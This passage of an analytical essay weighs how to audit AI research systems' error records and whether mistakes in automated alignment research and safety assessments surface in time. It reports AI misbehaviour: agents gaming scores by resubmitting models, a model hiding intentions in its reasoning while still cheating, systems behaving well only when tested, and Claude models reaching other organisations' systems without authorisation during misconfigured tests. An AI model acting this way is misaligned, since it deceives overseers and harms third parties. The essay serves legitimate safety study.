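| Google DeepMind, May 2026 | Already written in Lean by volunteers and others | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| Epoch AI, September 2026 | Bloom picked hard, interesting ones | 68 | 2 | 2.9% |
| First Proof, second round | Mathematicians offered their own unpublished results | 10 | 7 | 70% |

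The models and scoring differ too. First Proof counted a problem as solved if any of four systems received a passing grade. The number of successes is also open to argument. The nine successes in DeepMind's May run were separate statements from seven problems, and Adamczewski and Bloom consider four of those problems unambiguously resolved.

All four shares measure how often a system solves a problem, not how often its claims are wrong. In Epoch AI's test, a model that ran out of money submitted no valid proof, and the Lean checker rejected invalid proofs. Astra therefore failed on 66 of 68 conjectures without releasing a false result. An overseer deciding whether to believe a finding needs the error rate among released claims.

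### Why the newest version looks best

A developer could count every finding and still mislead people by comparing versions too early. Suppose versions A, B and C of a system come out six months apart, and each releases 1,000 findings on its first day, of which 400 are wrong. People will eventually discover 15% of the wrong findings (e = 0.3 and d = 0.5), or 60 per version, an average of four years after release. The table shows how many errors people have found in each version's work.

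| Time since A's release | Version A | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 0 | not yet released |
| 12 months | 13 | 7 | 0 |
| 18 months | 19 | 13 | 7 |
| 24 months | 24 | 19 | 13 |

After two years, the three versions have 24, 19 and 13 known errors. They are equally unreliable, and the newest, C, has about half as many known errors as the oldest only because people have had less time to find them. Comparing the versions at the same age corrects for this. Each had seven known errors six months after release and 13 after a year.

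Even with this correction, a twofold improvement could be hard to see. If C had only 200 wrong findings, people would find about seven of its errors in the first year instead of 13, and counts this small vary by three or four through luck alone. Randomly auditing 200 findings from each version would reveal about 80 errors in A's work and 40 in C's, a difference that luck is very unlikely to produce.

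Comparing at equal age also assumes that people search for errors equally well in every period. Suppose a better checking tool appears 18 months after A's release and doubles the rate at which people find the remaining errors. C would then have 19 known errors at the age of one year, compared with A's 13, and would look worse only because of the new tool. The overseer can correct for this by running the new tool on samples from all three versions.

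### Whether the record carries over

Even an accurate track record may describe a system that the developer has already replaced. GPT-5.6 Sol solved none of the 68 conjectures in Epoch AI's test, so an overseer relying on its record would have underestimated Astra. A new version could also be worse than its predecessor at some kinds of work.

When a new version of an AI research system replaces an old one, an overseer can give the old version's audits less weight. Suppose auditors found 20 errors in 200 findings from the old version (10%) and nine in the first 30 from the new one (30%). Weighting all the audits equally gives an error rate of 12.6%. If each old audit counts as only a tenth of a new one, the estimate is 11 errors in 50, or 22%. Statisticians call this a power prior. The right weight depends on how well the error rates of earlier versions predicted those of their successors,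 so estimating it requires records from several versions. Until those records exist, a weight near zero is the cautious choice.

Harder tasks cause a similar problem. Adamczewski and Bloom write that many of the Erdős problems AI had solved were obscure and required only small changes to well-known techniques. A long list of such successes would have been a poor predictor of performance on the 68 harder conjectures, on which four of the five models scored zero.

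An overseer can sometimes adjust a track record for a different mix of tasks. Kosmos was right about 79% of the time when just under a fifth of its statements were interpretations. If half of its future statements were interpretations, 30% came from data analysis and 20% came from the literature, its overall accuracy would be about 71%, assuming its accuracy for each kind stayed the same. This adjustment works only if the record already includes the new kind of work. An overseer can't adjust a record from biology to estimate accuracy in economics, and would need fresh audits there before relying on the system.

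A system may also do well only on the work that people check. Tao worries about Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being useful once people make it a target. He expects AI to make this worse, because generative models optimize for output that appears satisfactory. Suppose a system releases 300 computational findings, 5% of them wrong, and 700 interpretations, 40% of them wrong. If auditors only rerun code, the record shows an error rate of 5%, while the true rate is almost 30%. A developer who trains the system to improve its record will unintentionally widen that gap.

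The best way to keep a system from working more carefully on the findings that auditors will check is to draw the audit sample from all of its ordinary work after it has finished. The system can't treat those findings differently because they haven't been chosen yet. Special test problems don't offer this protection, since a system might recognise them as tests.

### A design for a better record

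People have already tried most parts of a better record separately. The first step is to register each task, its budget and the rule for failure before the system starts. Epoch AI did this for its 68 conjectures and reported every result. SCORE's replication teams did something similar by having outside researchers review their plans in advance.

When the system releases a claim, the developer should also register the probability that the claim is correct. In SCORE, human forecasters stated such probabilities about other people's papers. An AI system could do the same for its own findings, although the confidence expressed by the models tested in *When AI Co-Scientists Fail* poorly predicted whether they were right.

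Auditors then draw a random sample and check it. Bianchi and colleagues sampled machine learning papers at random, as did the *ReproBridge* team, so the same procedure should work for AI-generated papers. The published record should separate correct, wrong, undecided and unchecked findings, and it can also show how far each check has gone. According to *About FrontierMath* (2026), Epoch AI notes on another of its benchmarks when a computer program accepts a solution, but raises the headline score only after a mathematician confirms it.

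With stated probabilities and audit results, the overseer can score the system's calibration, meaning whether claims it rates at 80% turn out to be correct about 80% of the time. A common measure is the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For each claim, take the difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the claim is correct, 0 if it is wrong) and square it. The score is the average over all claims, and lower is better. If the true probability is p and the system states s, the expected score is

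p(1 − p) + (s − p)²

The second term is zero only when s equals p, so a system gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. Kosmos did not attach probabilities to its claims, but its results can illustrate the scoring. If it had stated 95% for all 102 statements, its score would have been 0.188. Stating 79.4% for all of them would have given 0.163, and stating the accuracy of each kind of statement would have given 0.153. The last option would also be the most useful to readers, who would learn to be more careful with the interpretations.

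Calibration scoring fails if the overseer counts every unrefuted claim as correct. Suppose a system states 60% confidence in each of 1,000 claims, and 600 are correct. If people have refuted only 40 of the 400 wrong claims and the overseer counts the other 960 as correct, the system gets a Brier score of 0.168, where lower is better. It would have scored 0.038 by overstating its confidence at 96%. With the true verdicts, stating 60% scores 0.240 and stating 96% scores 0.370. The overseer should therefore calculate the score from audited claims only.

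A system could also improve its score by releasing many trivial claims and stating 99% confidence in each. Comparing systems on the same registered tasks prevents this.

The last step is to publish the results by cohort, with the version, the release date and how old each finding was when its error came to light. Epoch AI does part of this for mathematics by dating its updates and listing its official runs separately from other attempts. It also proposes to leave out problems solved before a later model's training data ends, so that a memorised answer doesn't count as a new success. But its test measures how many problems a model can solve. No developer appears to have published a cohort record of errors in its system's published findings.

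The cost would be modest for a large company. If a new version came out every two months and auditors checked 100 findings from each, they would check 600 a year. At ten hours per check, that is 6,000 hours, or the work of three to four full-time auditors. Checking 100 findings would give only a rough estimate of each version's error rate, but that is enough to help a laboratory decide whether a system's leads are worth testing.

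## When an error cannot be allowed to surface later

A laboratory can reasonably follow up an AI system's leads even if some are wrong. If the gene DCTN1 turns out to have nothing to do with cholesterol, the team that tested the link loses only the time and materials spent on the experiment. Waiting for errors to surface makes sense in cases like this, where the harm builds slowly, stops when someone finds the error, and can be repaired. A late discovery helps much less when the harm is permanent, as when a wrong finding about a drug is retracted after the drug has killed a patient.

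### Losses that stop and losses that don't

Let p be the probability that a finding is correct. If the harm is reversible, a wrong finding costs something every month until people discover the error or stop using the finding, so

expected loss = (1 − p) × loss per month × expected months until discovery or the end of use

Suppose p is 0.9, a wrong finding causes a loss of 1 unit a month, and people would use it for 24 months if no one found the error. If errors take 48 months on average to surface, with a constant hazard, a wrong finding stays in use for about 19 months on average, and the expected loss is about 1.9 units. If audits cut the average time to surface to three months, the expected loss falls to about 0.3 units.

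Both figures are based on the assumption that every error is eventually found. By the earlier estimates, people will recognise at most about 18 of every 100 wrong findings. If they recognise 18, after an average of 48 months, the expected loss is 2.3, barely below the 2.4 if nobody ever found an error. So even when harm is reversible, most of the benefit comes from deliberately searching for errors.

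If acting on a wrong finding causes an irreversible loss L straight away, the formula is simpler:

expected loss = (1 − p) × L

Once someone has acted on an error, discovering it sooner doesn't reduce the expected loss. If the probability that a result is correct (p) is 0.9 and the loss from acting on an error (L) is 1,000, the expected loss is 100. A check that catches 70% of errors reduces this to 30, but only if it happens before anyone acts.

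The expected loss would fall to 1.9, as in the reversible case, only if p were 99.81%. By the rule of three, it would take a record of about 1,600 thorough checks without an error to support this figure. Nobody will have such a record for decisions to release a new AI model, because a developer makes only a few of them a year.

### The argument about safety assessments

Research on whether an AI system is safe to deploy may involve a loss of the second kind. Developers hope to automate alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems act as people intend. Bowkis and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute argue that automating this research could lead a developer to deploy a dangerous system while believing it is safe, even if none of the AIs doing the research tries to sabotage it.

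In an imagined chain of systems, Agent N helps human researchers produce an overall safety assessment of its successor, Agent N+1. The assessment is an estimate of the probability that Agent N+1 is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys Agent N+1, which then helps to assess Agent N+2.

Researchers cannot safely test a powerful system by giving it a real opportunity to cause a catastrophe, so they rely on proxies such as honesty tests, signals from inside the model, and experiments on weaker models. They then have to judge how much they can learn about the new system from these results. Bowkis and colleagues call this a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, meaning one that has no clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Even work that looks routine involves such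 judgements. For example, an agent that tests a model for bad behaviour has to decide which behaviours to look for and how to interpret an ambiguous response.

Mistakes in these judgements can easily go unnoticed. Besides the effect of training on approval, AI agents may make mistakes that no human reviewer would think to look for. In one of the paper's examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the test's purpose to the model being tested. Later systems may also base their arguments on concepts that people can't follow. The premise that mistakes are hard to notice is partly a forecast, since Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many of today's errors are fairly easy to catch.

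A safety assessment can also be wrong even when every paper behind it is sound. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence against scheming but all assume the same theory of why AI assistants behave as they do. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a new system is scheming, and each paper reports a reassuring result that is half as likely from a scheming system as from a safe one. If the ten results are independent, the probability of scheming falls to about 1 in 4,100.

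Now suppose there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is wrong, in which case a scheming system would produce all ten results as readily as a safe one. The probability of scheming is then about 1 in 41, a hundred times as high. More papers based on the same theory would hardly lower that probability. A random audit of the papers might not help either, because each could report its own experiment correctly.

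Agents built on the same model add further correlations, some of which nobody will know about. A developer could ask an agent to pick a few key papers, which would be easier to combine, but would then have to trust the agent's choice.

Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travelled through a substance called the aether, and gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's work in 1905. That delay was tolerable, but a developer that relies on a mistaken safety assessment may deploy the system before anyone corrects the mistake. Griffin (2026), in *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, calls tasks like safety assessment "unsafe to verify" and suggests that this could make safety research harder to automate than research that makes AI more capable.

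The first three steps seem to describe correctly what could go wrong, although nobody knows how often it would. The last step depends on what a misaligned system would do after release. If it first misbehaved in small ways that people noticed, they could still correct the assessment in time.

### How much of the work experiments can check

Carlsmith is more hopeful because he thinks people can test much of the research. He sorts research by how people evaluate it. They judge what he calls "number-go-up" work by whether a clear measurement has improved, and normal science by experiments, predictions and mathematics. They can't rely mainly on either kind of check for the conceptual research mentioned earlier.

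Carlsmith classes much current alignment research as normal science. One of his examples is an experiment in which researchers penalised a model for revealing bad intentions in its written reasoning. The model stopped revealing them but went on cheating. Someone could easily have mistaken the cleaner reasoning for a safety improvement, and the experiment exposed the problem without harming anyone. Carlsmith adds that AI researchers can run experiments much faster than biologists can, and can inspect a model's internals in a way neuroscientists can't inspect a brain.

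His plan is to automate the testable research first and use it to find better ways of evaluating the rest. For instance, researchers could put subtle mistakes into philosophical arguments and measure whether AI assistance helps people who can't spot them on their own. They could also train a model on easy problems and check its work on harder ones that people can still grade. Good results there would be some evidence of how the model would do on problems too hard for people to grade.

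Carlsmith accepts that nobody can safely test whether a superintelligence would take over the world if it could, but argues that evidence often supports predictions about situations nobody has tried. For example, he can be confident that his acquaintance Bob wouldn't stab him if handed a butcher's knife, without first handing him one. The comparison works only if Bob's past behaviour is a fair sample. An AI system that recognised tests and behaved well only during them would give a misleading sample, and Carlsmith agrees that this is a crucial problem.

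Carlsmith and Bowkis and colleagues therefore disagree less than it first seems. Carlsmith says that a safety assessment is at least partly conceptual, because someone has to combine different kinds of evidence into one estimate of risk. He notes that a developer can repeat a failed training run but may get no second chance after a flawed safety assessment. But he is cautiously optimistic that people can build AI systems as good as the best human alignment researchers without major conceptual advances that experiments can't check. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that people can judge the combined evidence well enough, even when the experiments are sound.

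### What automated researchers have achieved

The best evidence that AI can do the testable part is *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study by Chen, Wen and Kirchner. For each of ten known problems, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train a small open model to behave better. The problems included deception, invented facts and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). Each agent proposed a training method, applied it for about 30 minutes on one chip, and sent the model to a separate evaluator. The agent could repeat this for up to 48 hours.

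The agents saw their scores on three to five benchmarks but never the test questions, and they didn't know that another benchmark existed. Each score was the share of the gap to perfect performance that a method closed. To keep agents from neglecting a difficult benchmark, the team combined the scores with a geometric mean. A method that closed 80% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero instead of the 53% that an ordinary average would give.

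According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the problem. For all ten problems, the top method also improved results on the hidden benchmark. The selected methods still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. When the agents trained against only one benchmark, the gains did not carry over. A bad method used half an hour of computing and the evaluator detected it immediately, so the agents could fail hundreds of times without doing any damage.

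The agents also did better than 28 human safety researchers, but the comparison is uneven, and Chen and colleagues don't treat it as a direct one. On deception, the best method from each of several runs closed 85% of the gap on average, while the average proposal from six people closed 20%. Anthropic says that Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best human one. The human researchers also couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

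In a further trial, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8. Within about 60 hours it closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the released model. The score came from Petri, a tool in which one AI model tests another in invented scenarios. Petri was an independent test in the main study, but here Sonnet 5 was working to raise the Petri score directly, so the 65% is weaker evidence that the model would behave well elsewhere.

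The study's other checks had gaps too. The team rejected methods that clearly harmed a model's general abilities, but the test could reliably detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 percentage points. Instruction-following scores fell with all ten methods, by 9.5 to 12 points with five of them, but all ten passed.

A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, an agent had resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a better score by chance. None of the 39 supplied a method that the team reported as its best. But the monitor and the agents were all Claude Opus 4.8, so the monitor may have missed some of the same things as the agents. Anthropic thinks the monitor caught most of the cheating because the model's written reasoning still tends to reveal it, and warns that this may not be true of future models.

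These results support Carlsmith's optimism about testable research but barely affect the argument about safety assessments, because an agent can lower a deception score without showing that a new system is safe to deploy. Chen and colleagues chose problems with objective benchmarks partly because Bowkis and colleagues had argued that automating other kinds of safety research could be dangerous.

### Whether past failures were the easy ones

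Some researchers think the danger of a single fatal mistake is much smaller than it once seemed. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, who left his AI safety job because he expects current methods to be enough, is quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*: "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He argues that progress has been smooth and that no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, says developers can improve their safeguards step by step as models improve. Researchers also build "model organisms", models deliberately made to misbehave, to try out remedies safely.

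In *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, Garriga-Alonso answers the objection that today's models are too weak to attempt anything worse. He replies that they are also too weak to hide such plans in their written reasoning, and nobody has yet seen them plot there to take over the world. He therefore expects developers can use one well-behaved model to help supervise the next, though he says he is not fully convinced.

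Leike cautions that researchers are still working "on easy mode", because models aren't yet superhuman. Evan Hubinger, also at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* that the misaligned characters models have adopted so far are ones people can easily recognise as misaligned. A long run of survivable failures is weak evidence about the failures people have missed, because it includes only the ones they discovered.

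In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during security tests. The tests were supposed to run offline but were misconfigured. Anthropic's pre-release checks had given no sign of misbehaviour this serious. One incident took place in January, but Anthropic found it only in August, after its first search had missed the relevant records.

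The company had also misjudged the three incidents it already knew about. In July it described them as closer to operational failures, because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. After more analysis, it concluded that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the systems were real, and said it should not have relied on what the models said they believed. This weakens Garriga-Alonso's argument, which depends on written reasoning being mostly honest.

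Still, the mistakes were survivable. Anthropic corrected its assessment, added tests for this behaviour and found lower rates of it in newer models. But other organisations bore some of the harm, and seven months is a long time for the company that ran the test to miss a serious incident.

### Which errors surface early

The table sorts safety research by how an error would probably come to light. The timings are rough judgements.

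| Work | What would reveal an error | When | Harm by then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reducing a failure that benchmarks measure | A hidden benchmark or a larger model | Hours to days | Wasted computing |
| Testing remedies on a model made to misbehave | Further experiments | Days to months | Little, if the model stays contained |
| Predicting a stronger model's behaviour from a weaker one's | Tests on the stronger model | Once it exists | Little, if containment holds |
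| Ruling out rare failures, or ones that appear only after days of work | Very long tests or wide use | Possibly after release | Possibly serious |
| Judging that a system is safe to deploy | The system's behaviour in use | After release, if ever | Possibly irreversible |

Developers can let errors surface later in the first two kinds of work, and in the third if they can contain the stronger model. For the last two, they need either good evidence before release or a form of release that limits the damage an undiscovered error can do.

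### What staged deployment adds

In a staged deployment, a developer first releases a system to a few users or with limited powers, and widens access if nothing goes wrong. This helps when a deployed system would cause irreversible harm only after some time, because people then have a chance to find the error first. Let a be the average number of months until the harm and m the average number until discovery. If both have constant hazards and the system stays in use until one of them happens, the chance that the harm comes first is m / (a + m), and

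expected loss = (1 − p) × L × m / (a + m)

The table gives hypothetical values, with p at 0.9.

| Deployment | Months to harm (a) | Months to discovery (m) | Harm comes first | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full release, little monitoring | 12 | 48 | 80% | 0.08 × L |
| Full release, close monitoring | 12 | 3 | 20% | 0.02 × L |
| Limited release, close monitoring | 60 | 3 | 5% | 0.005 × L |
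| Limited release that also hides the error | 60 | 15 | 20% | 0.02 × L |

The last row shows the main weakness of staging. A system with few powers has few opportunities to misuse them, so limits that delay the harm can delay discovery of the error by just as long. The developer then gains time but is no more likely to find the error before it does harm. A scheming system would be worse still, because it could behave well until the developer removed the limits.

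A small first stage can also miss rare failures. If a system fails dangerously once in 100,000 uses, a trial of 10,000 uses has a 90% chance of showing no such failures. Ten million uses after full release would produce about 100 of them.

Close monitoring has to work as well. Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour seen in its four incidents. But a monitor that reviews a model's reasoning afterwards would have missed the most serious incident, because that reasoning led it to classify the target as simulated. The limits must also hold in practice. All four incidents happened during testing, when the models should have had no way to reach anyone else's computers.
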